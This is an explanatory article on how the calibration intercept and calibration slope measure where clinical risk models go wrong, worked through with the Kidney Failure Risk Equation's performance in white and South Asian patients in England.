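# Calibration intercept and calibration slope by ethnic group: measuring where a risk model's predictions go wrong

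## What the calibration intercept and calibration slope measure

The calibration intercept and calibration slope describe how well a risk model's probabilities agree with what later happens to people. A risk model is any formula or machine-learning system that takes facts about a person and returns the probability of an event, such as a heart attack within ten years or rearrest within two years. The intercept measures whether those probabilities are too high or too low on average, and the slope measures whether they are too extreme or too moderate. Both come from a regression of the outcomes on the predictions, so an analyst who has the outcomes and predictions can compute them for a whole population or for each ethnic group in it.

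Many risk models calculate a weighted sum of a person's characteristics. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) uses the teaching example of a model that predicts a patient's risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. The model multiplies each of eight characteristics (age, sex, a previous heart attack and so on) by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. The total is called the linear predictor, or LP. In a logistic model, which is a standard choice for yes-or-no events, LP is the log odds of the predicted risk. Odds are the probability of the event divided by the probability of no event, so a risk of 20% means odds of 0.25, and the natural logarithm of 0.25 is −1.39. A risk of 50% has log odds of 0, 5% has −2.94 and 80% has +1.39. Log odds have no upper or lower limit, so adding any constant to a person's LP still gives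 a value that converts to a probability between 0 and 1. A neural network may not provide such a sum, but the analyst can convert its predicted probability into log odds and use that as LP.

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank people who have the event above people who do not. The usual measure is the c-statistic, which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who had the event than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives a c-statistic of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The heart attack model has a c-statistic of 0.81.

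Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and how often events occur. Of 100 people with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should have the event. The c-statistic depends only on the order of the predictions, so a model can rank people well and still be badly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the c-statistic unchanged, even though women at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

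The same thing happens with real models. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, which ranked 2 million British patients almost equally well (c-statistics of 0.771 and 0.776). But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If doctors intervened at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham 206.

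The simplest check on calibration is to count. Adding up the predicted probabilities gives the expected number of events, and dividing the observed number by the expected number gives the O/E ratio. A ratio above 1 means that the model underpredicted risk, and a ratio below 1 that it overpredicted. (Some papers print the inverse, E/O, so the direction needs checking each time.)

### One equation, fitted twice

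To get the slope, the analyst applies the model to people whose data the developers did not use, records who had the event (Y = 1), and fits a logistic regression with LP as the only predictor:

logit P(Y=1) = a + b × LP

The logit function turns a probability into log odds. If the model's predictions were right, the true log odds would equal LP, so a would be 0 and b would be 1. The fitted b is the calibration slope. When b is below 1, the predictions are too extreme: high predicted risks are too high and low ones are too low. When b is above 1, the predictions are too close to the average.

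The calibration intercept takes a second fit. The analyst enters LP as an offset, a term whose coefficient the software holds at 1, and estimates only the constant:

logit P(Y=1) = calibration intercept + LP

The calibration intercept is the constant that, when added to everyone's linear predictor (LP), makes the expected number of events equal the observed number. It is 0 exactly when the O/E ratio is 1, positive when the model underpredicts and negative when it overpredicts. The older name for it is calibration-in-the-large. The definition is stable across the methods literature. *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016), *Towards reliable predictive analytics* (2023) and *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) all fix the slope at 1 to define the intercept.

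Two hypothetical patterns of error show what the calibration intercept and slope mean in terms of risk. In the first, the calibration intercept is 0.5 and the slope is 1. In the second, the slope is 0.7 and the intercept a, estimated together with the slope, is 0.

| Predicted risk | True risk, intercept 0.5 and slope 1 | True risk, a = 0 and slope 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 11% |
| 20% | 29% | 27% |
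| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 80% | 87% | 73% |

The 29% in the middle column comes from adding 0.5 to −1.39, the log odds of 20%, and converting the result, −0.89, back to a probability. The 27% beside it comes from multiplying −1.39 by 0.7 and converting −0.97. An intercept of 0.5 raises everyone's risk, because it multiplies everyone's odds by 1.65. A slope of 0.7 moves everyone's risk towards 50%, so it raises low risks and lowers high ones. With this slope, the relative error is largest for the person with a 5% prediction, whose true risk is more than double the prediction.

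In practice, a model's predictions can be wrong in level with little error in slope, much as in the middle column. *Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival* tests a score that predicts the chance that a patient's circulation returns after a cardiac arrest outside hospital, using patients in the Taiwanese city of Chiayi. The intercept was +0.71 and the slope was 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval for the slope that included 1. An intercept of 0.71 means that the actual odds were about twice the predicted odds, so a patient with a predicted chance of 20% had an actual chance of about 34%.

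The heart attack model that Riley's group use has the opposite fault. Its O/E ratio was 1.01, close to the ideal of 1, but its slope was 0.72 because it overestimated risk for patients with predictions above 20%. A model can also have both faults. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues describes a model for obstructive coronary artery disease, developed on 5,677 patients at European and American centres, that had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 when tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck.

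That paper also groups the usual causes of miscalibration. Disease is more common in some places than in others, for reasons that the predictors only partly capture, so a model from a high-incidence setting tends to overpredict in a low-incidence one. This is mostly an error in the overall level of predicted risk. Overfitting typically produces a slope below 1. It occurs when developers use a modelling strategy too complex for their data and the model fits random noise. Differences in measurement can also cause miscalibration. If one hospital's equipment reads systematically higher than another's, every predicted risk that depends on the reading shifts with it.

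The O/E ratio and the calibration intercept always agree on the direction of an error, but not on its size. For ADNEX, in 894 women of whom 49% had a malignant tumour, the O/E ratio was 1.23 and the intercept was 0.81, which means that the predicted odds were too low by a factor of more than two. When events are common, the ratio cannot rise far above 1 because the observed proportion cannot exceed 100%. In the table's middle column, an intercept of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1.6 at a predicted risk of 5% but only 1.24 at 50%. Ethnic groups with the same intercept can therefore have quite different O/E ratios if their base rates (the proportion who have the event) differ.

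Many models that predict the time until an event have no calibration intercept. The usual type, the Cox proportional hazards model, leaves the underlying rate of events over time unspecified, and any constant would be absorbed into that rate, as the documentation of CalibrationCurves, a package for the statistical language R, explains. Analysts then report the slope together with the O/E ratio at a chosen time. Riley and colleagues do this for a model of breast cancer recurrence within five years and find a slope of 1.10, with a confidence interval that includes 1, and an O/E ratio of 1.27. Someone who saw only the slope would have accepted a model that predicted about a fifth fewer recurrences than occurred.

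### The wrong intercept

The first fit also has an intercept, a, and confusing it with the calibration intercept causes errors. The value of a is the log odds of the event for a person whose LP is 0, which means a predicted risk of 50%. This is seldom useful, because in many medical populations hardly anyone has a predicted risk near 50%.

In the last column of the table, a is exactly 0. If half the people in a group have a predicted risk of 5% and half have 20%, the expected number of events per 1,000 people is 125, but about 194 occur. The O/E ratio is 1.55 and the calibration intercept is 0.56, which is serious underprediction. A reader who mistook a for the calibration intercept would conclude that the predictions were right on average.

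For the heart attack model, the error is in the other direction. The mean LP in its validation data was −3.52, a risk of about 3%, so a patient at LP = 0 is far out in the tail. Given the slope of 0.72 and the close match between expected and observed deaths, the free a should be roughly −0.6, a back-of-the-envelope figure that treats the linear predictors as normally distributed. Read as a calibration intercept, −0.6 would indicate heavy overprediction, but the actual calibration intercept was 0.019.

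The mix-up persists partly because software and papers use one word for both numbers. On the RDocumentation page for the R package *pmcalibration*, the two fits to the same simulated data give −0.11 with the offset and −0.076 without it. According to that page, the function val.prob in the R package rms prints the second number under the label "Intercept". The gap is too small to matter there because the slope is 1.06, and the two intercepts are equal when the slope is 1. The difference grows as the slope moves away from 1 and as the predictions move away from 50%, and both happen in an overfitted model for a rare disease.

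Some recent papers still misinterpret the calibration intercept. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) fits a and b together, calls a the calibration intercept, and interprets a negative value as overall overprediction, which only the offset fit supports. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* reports an intercept of −1.83 and wrongly interprets it as underestimation of risk, with a mean prediction well below the observed 14.7%. But the paper also reports an expected calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed risk across bins of patients) of 0.341, and this error could not exceed 0.294 if the mean prediction were below 14.7%. The model almost certainly overpredicted, so a clinic that recalibrated by the paper's description would adjust the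 risks in the wrong direction.

### "Spread", and the argument over a name

The British statistician David Cox proposed the calibration slope in 1958 in "Two further applications of a model for binary regression", published in *Biometrika*. The article does not use the term "calibration". Cox called the slope a measure of "spread" and distinguished probabilities that "do not vary enough" (slope above 1) from those that "vary too much" (slope below 1).

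That history comes from Stevens and Poppe (2020), in *Validation of clinical prediction models*, who think the later name has been harmful. They argue that a slope of 1 is compatible with very poor calibration, and demonstrate this with an equation that predicts the difference between a patient's blood pressure in the clinic and at home. On one validation dataset the slope was 1.015. When they added 30 mm Hg to the equation's constant, its predictions were too high for every patient, by between 4 and 60 mm Hg, but the slope was still 1.015. The slope could not change, because adding a constant to every prediction shifts a fitted line sideways without changing its steepness.

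They also found that, among 33 validation papers from 2016 and 2017 that used the term "calibration slope", 25 explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration, and 17 reported it as their only measure of calibration. Only nine of the 33 also reported the intercept. The slope alone does not show whether a model's predicted risks are too high or too low overall, so about half of these papers left that open.

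Their other evidence comes from 12 studies of deep vein thrombosis. An earlier team had developed a prediction rule on 11 of the datasets and validated it on the twelfth, repeating this until each dataset had been used once for validation. Across the 12 validations, the slope was almost uncorrelated with the E/O ratio (0.016) and the intercept (−0.059), but strongly correlated with the c-statistic (0.95). This is probably to be expected. Where the predictors separate patients less sharply than they did in development, the model ranks patients less well, and predictions that assume the original separation become too extreme. Twelve validations of one kind of model do not establish that the correlation is always so high, and it would break down if developers corrected for overfitting in some settings and not in others. But the result fits Cox's word better than the modern one.

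Stevens and Poppe would prefer to call the calibration slope "the Cox slope" or "Cox's measure of spread", but they concede that the existing term is "deeply embedded" in the literature and that more explicit alternatives, such as "the coefficient of our logistic calibration analysis", are inconveniently long. The field has kept the name, and both 2024 guidance papers use it. The name is also defensible. Once the level is known to be right, a slope away from 1 does mean that some people's risks are wrong, so the slope measures calibration as long as the intercept or the O/E ratio is reported with it. Van Calster and colleagues, in the 2024 guidance, describe the intercept and slope as "height" and "width". Stevens and Poppe's main recommendation is only that nobody report either number alone, and there seems to be no disagreement about that.

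### Four levels of calibration

Even together, the calibration intercept and slope are a fairly lenient test of calibration. Van Calster and colleagues (2016) define four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before.

- **Mean calibration**: the average predicted risk equals the base rate. The calibration intercept or the O/E ratio tests this. A useless model that gives everyone the base rate passes.
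- **Weak calibration**: the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1.
- **Moderate calibration**: among people with any given predicted risk, that proportion has the event. Of those at 25%, one in four does.
- **Strong calibration**: predicted risk matches the event rate for every combination of predictor values.

Weak calibration is a weak criterion because it summarizes the whole relation between predicted and true risk as a straight line on the log-odds scale. If the true relation is curved, the line can still have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The same paper simulates two such cases. In one, a predictor has a curved effect but the model includes it as a straight line. In the other, two predictors interact strongly, so the effect of each depends on the value of the other, but the model omits the interaction. In both cases, the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1 on the 10,000 patients used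 for development, because standard fitting of a logistic model guarantees these values. A flexible curve fitted to the same data departs from the ideal line.

The pmcalibration page has a similar example on new data. The intercept of −0.11 and the slope of 1.06 both have confidence intervals that include the ideal values, but a flexible curve shows that people with a predicted risk of about 3% had a true risk of nearly 10%. At the worst point, the prediction was off by 14 percentage points.

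A calibration curve plots predicted risk on the horizontal axis against the observed proportion of events on the vertical axis, smoothed across people with similar predictions. Perfect calibration is the diagonal. An older method sorts people into ten equal groups by predicted risk and plots one point per group. Riley's group use the heart attack model to show why this is a poor substitute. Most patients had low predictions, so nine of the ten points fell below 20%, and the tenth averaged everyone above that at about 40%. The worst overprediction was beyond 40%, where there was no point, and a slope drawn through the ten points would have the same gap.

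How much miscalibration matters depends on the predicted risks at which doctors make decisions. In the same example, calibration was very good between 5% and 10%, the range in which doctors might change treatment, and a patient would probably get the same care at a risk of 50% as at 70%. The slope of 0.72 does not show this, so it helps to print the calibration curve beside the intercept and slope.

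The 2016 paper argues for aiming at moderate calibration. It proves that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model have at least as much net benefit as treating everyone or treating no one. (Net benefit counts the correct treatments and subtracts the unnecessary ones, weighted by how harmful they are.) Weak calibration does not guarantee this. Strong calibration would be better still, but it is out of reach. Just four predictors with three values each give 81 combinations, and in the paper's simulations, a correctly specified model developed on 10,000 patients and tested on another 10,000 still showed scatter around the line of perfect calibration. It took 10 million patients in each set to bring the points onto the line.

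The paper recommends at least 200 people with the event and 200 without it for a flexible calibration curve, and at least 100 of each for the intercept and slope. Many datasets have fewer than 200 events in a smaller ethnic group, which is one practical reason why researchers comparing groups so often use the intercept and slope instead.

### Within one ethnic group

To compute the measures for an ethnic group, the analyst leaves the model unchanged and runs both fits on that group's members alone. Riley and colleagues recommend this as part of a fairness check. It falls between the moderate and strong levels of calibration. It tests whether predictions are accurate for a particular set of people, whether or not the model uses ethnicity as a predictor, but it does not test every combination of predictor values.

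Whole-population figures can easily hide poor calibration in a small group. Suppose 10,000 people all have a predicted risk of 20%, which is correct for 9,000 of them. The other 1,000 belong to one ethnic group for which the calibration intercept is 0.5, so their true risk is 29%. The model predicts 2,000 events and about 2,092 occur. The overall O/E ratio is 1.05, which few readers would worry about, but the ratio within the group is 1.46.

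*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) gives the formal ideal, calibration within groups, under which the expected outcome among members of any group with a given score equals that score. This is moderate calibration required within each group. It does not require groups to have equal base rates or equal average predictions. If the event is twice as common in one group, a calibrated model will on average give that group's members twice the risk. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that when the condition fails, two people with the same predicted risk face different true risks depending on their group. A threshold for treatment or detention then corresponds to a different true risk for each of them. The paper adds that a decision-maker who can see group membership gains an incentive to treat the two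 differently.

An intercept and slope for each group are a partial test of that ideal, and the intercept in particular can mislead. Suppose the relation between predicted and true risk in the last column of the table, with a slope of 0.7 and an a of 0, holds for everybody. The low-risk group above, with predictions of 5% and 20%, had a calibration intercept of +0.56. In a second group, with predictions of 50% and 80%, about 613 events per 1,000 occur against 650 expected, and the calibration intercept is −0.18. The model underpredicts for the first group and overpredicts for the second, yet two people with the same predicted risk have the same true risk whichever group they belong to. The intercepts differ because the model's predictions are too extreme for everyone and the groups have different levels of risk. The first group would still be harmed by getting too little treatment, but shrinking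 everyone's predictions by one common factor would fix the problem without separate corrections by ethnicity. Only the slopes, or better the curves, let an analyst distinguish this situation from one in which the same score means different things in different groups.

The integrated calibration index (ICI), the average absolute distance between predicted risk and the calibration curve, is the most common way to sum up a group's whole curve in a single number. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, show that it is biased upward in small groups. An estimated curve deviates from the diagonal by chance, especially in a small sample, and taking absolute values counts every deviation, up or down, as error. They tested one well-calibrated model for death after a heart attack on random samples of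 different sizes from the same pool of patients. The index averaged 4.4 per thousand with 32,000 patients and 13.0 with 500, close to the 12.0 that a perfect model would produce at that size. A minority group of 500 would therefore appear about three times as badly calibrated as a majority group of 32,000, even if the groups differed only in size. The correction that removed the most bias in their tests lowered the average for 500 patients to 6.7.

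The calibration intercept and slope involve no absolute values, so they avoid this bias, and they preserve the direction of the error, unlike the index. They are still noisy in small samples. In the 2016 simulations, one nearly correct model had a slope of 1.00 in 10,000 new patients and 0.75 in 100 new patients, with a standard error of 0.27, so a confidence interval around 0.75 would easily have included 1.

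## The kidney failure equation in white and South Asian patients in England

The Kidney Failure Risk Equation estimates the probability that a patient with chronic kidney disease will need dialysis or a kidney transplant within two or five years. Its inputs are age, sex and two laboratory results. The estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) is an estimate, from a blood test, of how fast the kidneys filter blood, and the albumin-to-creatinine ratio (ACR) measures how much protein leaks into the urine. Risk goes up as eGFR falls and as ACR rises.

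Family doctors in England use the equation's five-year risk to decide which patients to send to a kidney specialist. The national guideline, NICE's *Chronic kidney disease* (2021), comes with a calculator for the equation. Under NHS North East London's local rules, *vCKD Referral criteria* (2026), doctors refer adults with a five-year risk above 5%. They also refer anyone with an ACR of 70 mg/mmol or more, unless diabetes is the known cause and the patient already has appropriate treatment. The older national rule was to refer patients with an eGFR below 30 or an ACR of at least 70.

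The equation is a Cox model, a type that usually has no calibration intercept. Its developers published a baseline for it, however, so it gives absolute risks:

five-year risk = 1 − S^exp(LP)

S is the baseline survival, the probability that a patient with a linear predictor (LP) of 0 gets through five years without kidney failure. An LP of 0 corresponds to the average patient in the North American data used to develop the equation in 2011. In 2016, researchers who tested the equation in 31 cohorts from several countries found that kidney failure was rarer outside North America. They kept the weights and proposed a separate baseline of S = 0.9365 for other countries, which gives a patient with an LP of 0 a five-year risk of 6.4%.

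Major, Shepherd and colleagues (2019), in *The Kidney Failure Risk Equation for prediction of end stage renal disease*, tested that version on 35,539 patients from 93 general practices in the East Midlands of England. The equation ranked patients very well, with a c-statistic of 0.926 at five years, but it overpredicted risk, mainly among people with predicted risks below 20%. They raised S to 0.9570, which lowers the average patient's risk to 4.3%. NICE recommends this UK version. They did not look at ethnic groups separately.

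### An error of level and an error of spread

Maher, Teece and colleagues (2023), in *Using the kidney failure risk equation to predict end-stage kidney disease*, used the same patients to test the equation as it stood before the UK recalibration. They excluded 5,115 people with no recorded ethnicity and 679 from groups too small to analyse, leaving 27,017 white and 2,728 South Asian patients.

| Within five years (95% confidence interval) | White | South Asian |
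|---|---|---|
| Kidney failures | 290 | 104 |
| Deaths | 5,421 | 220 |
| c-index | 0.908 (0.887 to 0.930) | 0.954 (0.937 to 0.971) |
| O/E ratio | 0.623 (0.505 to 0.740) | 0.979 (0.789 to 1.169) |
| Calibration intercept | −0.394 (−0.555 to −0.232) | 0.107 (−0.159 to 0.373) |
| Calibration slope | 1.05 (0.920 to 1.18) | 0.843 (0.690 to 0.995) |

The equation's predictions were too high for white patients. About 62 kidney failures occurred for every 100 predicted, and the intercept is well below 0. The slope is close to 1, so the same correction would work for white patients at both low and high risk.

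For South Asian patients the level was about right, and the confidence interval for the intercept includes 0. The slope is below 1, which means that the predictions were too extreme. The evidence for this is thin, because the upper limit of the interval is 0.995 and the group had only 104 events, barely more than the usual minimum of 100. (The paper's running text prints the lower limit as 0.630, but only the table's 0.690 makes the interval symmetric.)

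The confidence intervals for the two intercepts do not overlap, so the difference in level is hard to attribute to chance. The intervals for the slopes do overlap, and deciding whether the slopes differ requires a formal test like the one used for the heart transplant models in the next section.

In the 2019 study, the calibration slope was 1.080 for all 35,539 patients together but 0.843 in one group. The group's slope could not be inferred from the overall slope.

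### Why the ranking gave no warning

The equation has a better c-index but a worse calibration slope in South Asian patients than in white patients. The c-index, the c-statistic adapted to survival data, is the proportion of comparable pairs of patients in which the one whose kidneys failed earlier had the higher predicted risk.

Suppose three patients have predicted risks of 2%, 5% and 20%. If the intercept is −0.394 and the slope is 1, approximately as for white patients, their true risks are about 1.4%, 3.4% and 14%. If the slope is 0.843 and the predictions are right at 20%, the true risks are 2.9%, 6.3% and 20%. The patients rank in the same order in all three lists, so the c-index is the same too. Adding a constant to every LP in a group, or multiplying every LP by a positive number, never changes the ranking within that group.

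Maher and colleagues confirmed this when they updated the equation in several ways. Model 2 has a separate baseline for each ethnic group. Model 3 also multiplies LP by a separate factor for each group. Model 4 is a single equation with ethnicity as an extra predictor. Model 5 has new weights for all the predictors and lets the effects of eGFR and ACR differ by ethnicity.

| | White: c-index | White: O/E | White: slope | South Asian: c-index | South Asian: O/E | South Asian: slope |
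|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.908 | 0.623 | 1.05 | 0.954 | 0.979 | 0.843 |
| Model 2 | 0.908 | 0.938 | 1.05 | 0.954 | 1.00 | 0.843 |
| Model 3 | 0.908 | 0.946 | 1.02 | 0.954 | 0.967 | 0.917 |
| Model 4 | 0.908 | 0.938 | 1.05 | 0.954 | 1.01 | 0.843 |
| Model 5 | 0.919 | 1.12 | 0.905 | 0.957 | 0.972 | 0.950 |

The O/E ratio for white patients rose from 0.623 to 0.938 while their c-index stayed at 0.908. The c-index changed only with model 5, because new weights for eGFR and ACR can change how patients rank by predicted risk.

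Sweden is a more extreme case. Cleary, Prieto Merino and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a new albuminuria-free risk prediction equation for kidney failure*, applied the version for countries outside North America to 26,229 patients in Stockholm. The c-statistic was 0.950, almost the same as for South Asian patients in the East Midlands. The O/E ratio was 2.11, so more than twice as many patients needed dialysis or a transplant as the equation predicted. The c-statistics alone don't show that the equation worked less well in Stockholm.

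That explains how a high c-index can accompany a poor slope, but not why the c-index was higher in the South Asian group. The likely reason is that South Asian patients differed more from one another. In the middle half of the group, ACR ranged from 1.6 to 13.8, a more than eightfold difference, compared with about sixfold among white patients. Their ages also varied more, and 7% of them had a predicted risk of 15% or higher, compared with 3% of white patients. People whose risks differ widely are easier to rank, even with a model that exaggerates the differences. Stevens and Poppe's near-perfect correlation between slope and c-statistic came from studies of a single condition and does not carry over to a comparison like this one.

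Royston and Altman (2013), in *External validation of a Cox prognostic model*, make the same reservation. They interpret a slope below 1 as a sign that a model separates patients less well than it did in development, unless the mix of patients has changed. They add that one reason many researchers look at ranking first is that recalibration can correct poor calibration, whereas only a new model can improve poor ranking. This is a fair argument about which models are worth keeping, but patients still receive poorly calibrated predictions if their doctors use a model that has not been recalibrated.

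### Patients who leave and patients who die

Many patients are not followed for the full five years, because they move to another practice or join too late in the study. Statisticians call these patients censored. The median follow-up for white patients was 4.7 years, so more than half of them had less than five years of data. The regressions in the previous section require a known five-year outcome for every patient, which censored patients don't have.

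To estimate the slope, the analyst regresses the outcomes on LP as before, but with a Cox model instead of a logistic one. A Cox model can use a patient's data for as long as the patient was under observation, so those who leave early still contribute.

To check the overall level of the predictions, the analyst compares the average predicted risk with a Kaplan–Meier estimate of the observed risk. The Kaplan–Meier method finds the proportion who have the event among those still under observation at each moment, then combines these proportions into a risk over the whole period. McLernon, Giardiello and colleagues (2022) show the calculation for a breast cancer model in *Assessing Performance and Clinical Usefulness in Prediction Models With Survival Outcomes*. At five years, the Kaplan–Meier estimate was 51% and the average prediction was 50%, so the ratio of observed to predicted risk was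 1.02. The calibration slope was 1.06.

The intercept requires a scale on which the model is additive. Rearranging the formula for the kidney equation gives

log(−log(1 − risk)) = LP + log(−log S)

so log(−log) does for a Cox model what the log odds do for a logistic one. A constant added on this scale is a change in the baseline. At low risks the two scales nearly coincide (a risk of 5% is −2.97 on one and −2.94 on the other), so an intercept for a rare event means much the same on either.

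The analyst still has to fill in the outcome for patients who left early. One way is to use pseudo-observations, as Maher and colleagues did for their calibration curves. The analyst estimates the risk for the whole group, estimates it again without one patient, and uses the difference to calculate a number that stands in for that patient's outcome. Every patient gets such a number, so an ordinary regression can include them all.

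In survival data, the O/E ratio and the calibration intercept are separate estimates that weight patients differently. Unlike in a logistic model, one can therefore indicate overprediction while the other indicates underprediction. For South Asian patients, the O/E ratio of 0.979 indicates slight overprediction and the intercept of 0.107 slight underprediction. Both differences are within the range of chance, so the average predicted risk was probably about right.

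A patient who dies before kidney failure can never develop it, so death is a competing risk, an event that rules out the one being studied. The Kaplan–Meier method treats these patients like people who moved away, as if their kidneys might still fail later, so it overstates how many patients will reach kidney failure. The Aalen–Johansen method avoids this by counting them as people who will never have kidney failure.

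There were nearly 19 deaths for every kidney failure among white patients, who were on average six years older, and about two among South Asian patients. Maher and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier method for the figures in the first table, so −0.394 probably understates how much the equation overpredicts for white patients.

Accounting for competing deaths also changed the calibration slope of model 5 across both groups, from 1.015 to 0.886 (0.804 to 0.969). Model 6 has the same predictors but allows for competing deaths from the start, and it had a slope of 1.01 and an O/E ratio of 1.01. Maher and colleagues chose it as the best version and described its calibration measures as very close to 1. However, its calibration intercept was 0.286 (0.153 to 0.420), further from 0 than model 5's 0.035, so the choice of model 6 rests on the O/E ratio and the slope. Either the weighting of a few high-risk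 patients explains the discrepancy between the intercept and these two measures, or the model still underpredicts for those patients.

### What the intercept does at the 5% threshold

An intercept of −0.394 implies that doctors who refer white patients when the tested version predicts a 5% risk would be referring them at a true risk of about 3.4%. A white patient whose true risk is 5% would have a predicted risk of just over 7%.

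Whether that matters depends on what a 5% threshold means. It implies that one useful referral is worth 19 unnecessary ones, because the odds of a 5% risk are 1 to 19. Net benefit applies this exchange rate:

net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) / N

Here the true positives are the people referred who go on to kidney failure, the false positives are the people referred who do not, w is the odds at the threshold (1/19) and N is the number of patients. If doctors refer 100 patients with a true risk of 5%, they gain 5 and lose 95/19, which is also 5, so the net benefit is zero. If they refer 100 white patients with a prediction of 5% and a true risk of 3.4%, they gain 3.4 and lose 5.1. The net benefit is negative, so it would have been better to leave those patients with their family doctor. This harm comes entirely from the predictions being too high at the referral threshold,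 and it occurs even though the ranking of patients is unchanged.

The UK recalibration raised S from 0.9365 to 0.9570, which subtracts 0.40 from every patient's prediction on the log(−log) scale. White patients needed almost exactly this correction, but South Asian patients needed none. The intercept for South Asian patients under the UK version should therefore be about 0.107 + 0.40, or 0.51. By this arithmetic, which ignores the slope, a South Asian patient with a prediction of 5% from the calculator now in use has a true risk of about 8%. One with a prediction of 4% has a true risk of about 6.6% and does not get a referral on that criterion.

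Maher and colleagues conclude that the equation underpredicts for South Asian patients. The version they tested had an O/E ratio of 0.979, which hardly supports that conclusion, but the conclusion does follow for the version that doctors use. Changing the baseline S moves every group's intercept by the same amount, so the gap of 0.50 between the two groups remains unless each group gets its own S.

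There is independent evidence for such a gap. Stewart, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Use of the kidney failure risk equation*, followed 30,197 patients in Greater Manchester for five to six years and grouped them by their score on the UK version. Within the same score band, after adjustment for deprivation and other illnesses, Asian patients had 1.93 times the relative risk of dialysis or transplant that white patients had (1.27 to 2.94). A gap of 0.50 between intercepts should produce a factor of about 1.65, well inside that interval. The match is rough because the bands are broad and "Asian" is a wider category than South Asian.

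The scores did not match patients' absolute risk. For scores between 5% and 20%, the estimated probability of dialysis or transplant in a middling neighbourhood was 3.9% for Asian patients and 1.9% for white patients. Both are below 5%, partly because many patients died first. For scores above 20%, the estimates were 26% for Asian patients and 14% for white patients. White patients in this group were more likely to die than to need dialysis, while Asian patients were slightly more likely to need dialysis than to die. Stewart and colleagues point out that national guidance mentions neither ethnicity nor the risk of death as a factor in referral, and worry that doctors may refer too many older white patients while overlooking others at higher risk.

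### What the updated models changed

Each revised model in the table corrects only the type of error it adjusts for. Model 2 corrects the level for white patients but leaves the South Asian slope at 0.843. Model 4 gives almost the same results as model 2, as expected, because adding ethnicity as a predictor amounts to a separate shift for each group. Model 3 raises the South Asian slope to 0.917, with a confidence interval that includes 1.

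Model 5 is less of an improvement than the paper suggests. It ranks patients by risk a little better in both groups, and its overall accuracy for South Asian patients is clearly higher. But although it was built partly to correct overprediction in white patients, it underpredicts their risk, with an O/E ratio of 1.12 and a calibration intercept of 0.227 (0.046 to 0.409). The simpler models 2 and 3 are better calibrated for white patients.

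To see how the updates would affect referrals, Maher and colleagues took the 13,720 patients not already known to a specialist. They counted the patients doctors would refer at the start under the older rule (eGFR below 30 or ACR of at least 70) and under a rule requiring a predicted risk of at least 5% or an ACR of at least 70. The net benefit in the table is calculated from these counts, giving one useful referral the same weight as 19 unnecessary ones.

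| | Older rule | Model 2 | Model 5 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White: referrals | 635 | 539 | 380 | 371 |
| White: kidney failures caught / missed | 26 / 32 | 29 / 29 | 29 / 29 | 30 / 28 |
| White: net benefit per 10,000 patients | −5 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| South Asian: referrals | 146 | 211 | 178 | 191 |
| South Asian: kidney failures caught / missed | 19 / 5 | 23 / 1 | 23 / 1 | 23 / 1 |
| South Asian: net benefit per 10,000 patients | 58 | 62 | 70 | 67 |

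For white patients, the older rule was worse than referring nobody, at least at this trade-off between unnecessary and useful referrals, because it produced 23 unnecessary referrals for each useful one. The updated models refer far fewer white patients to a specialist and miss slightly fewer kidney failures. For South Asian patients, the updated models add between 32 and 65 referrals and reduce missed kidney failures from five to one.

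The gain for South Asian patients is small and uncertain. It depends on four patients, and the models were tested on the same data that produced them, which gave them an advantage. When Maher and colleagues used the 5% risk without the ACR criterion, models 2 to 4 had a lower net benefit for South Asian patients than the older rule did, so they recommend keeping the ACR criterion alongside the equation. They also want model 6 tested on a larger South Asian population before anyone adopts it.

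Every criterion missed about half of the white patients who reached kidney failure. The counts cover only the first assessment. Doctors repeat the calculation as patients' results change, so many of these people would presumably be referred later.

### Where the gap might come from

Diabetes does not fully explain why South Asian patients had a higher risk than white patients with the same score. It is the most common cause of kidney failure in rich countries, the equation does not include it, and 53% of the South Asian patients had it, compared with 31% of the white patients. But the Manchester analysis adjusted for diabetes and still found nearly double the risk in South Asian patients at the same score. The equation's developers also tried a six-variable version that included diabetes and high blood pressure, and it performed much like the four-variable version.

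A better explanation may be error in one of the equation's inputs, eGFR. *Performance of estimated glomerular filtration rate equations across ethnic groups* (Gama, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) compared estimated with directly measured kidney function in 15,879 adults at 11 UK centres. The eGFR formula that Maher and colleagues used overestimated kidney function by an average of 10.1 ml/min in white patients and 14.8 ml/min in South Asian patients. After adjustment for age, sex, body mass index and other factors, the difference was 4.3 ml/min. If this holds in chronic kidney disease, South Asian patients have worse kidney function on average than white patients with the same eGFR, and the equation underestimates their risk. The evidence is indirect because most people in the study had cancer or blood disease and better kidney function than the patients the equation is meant for.

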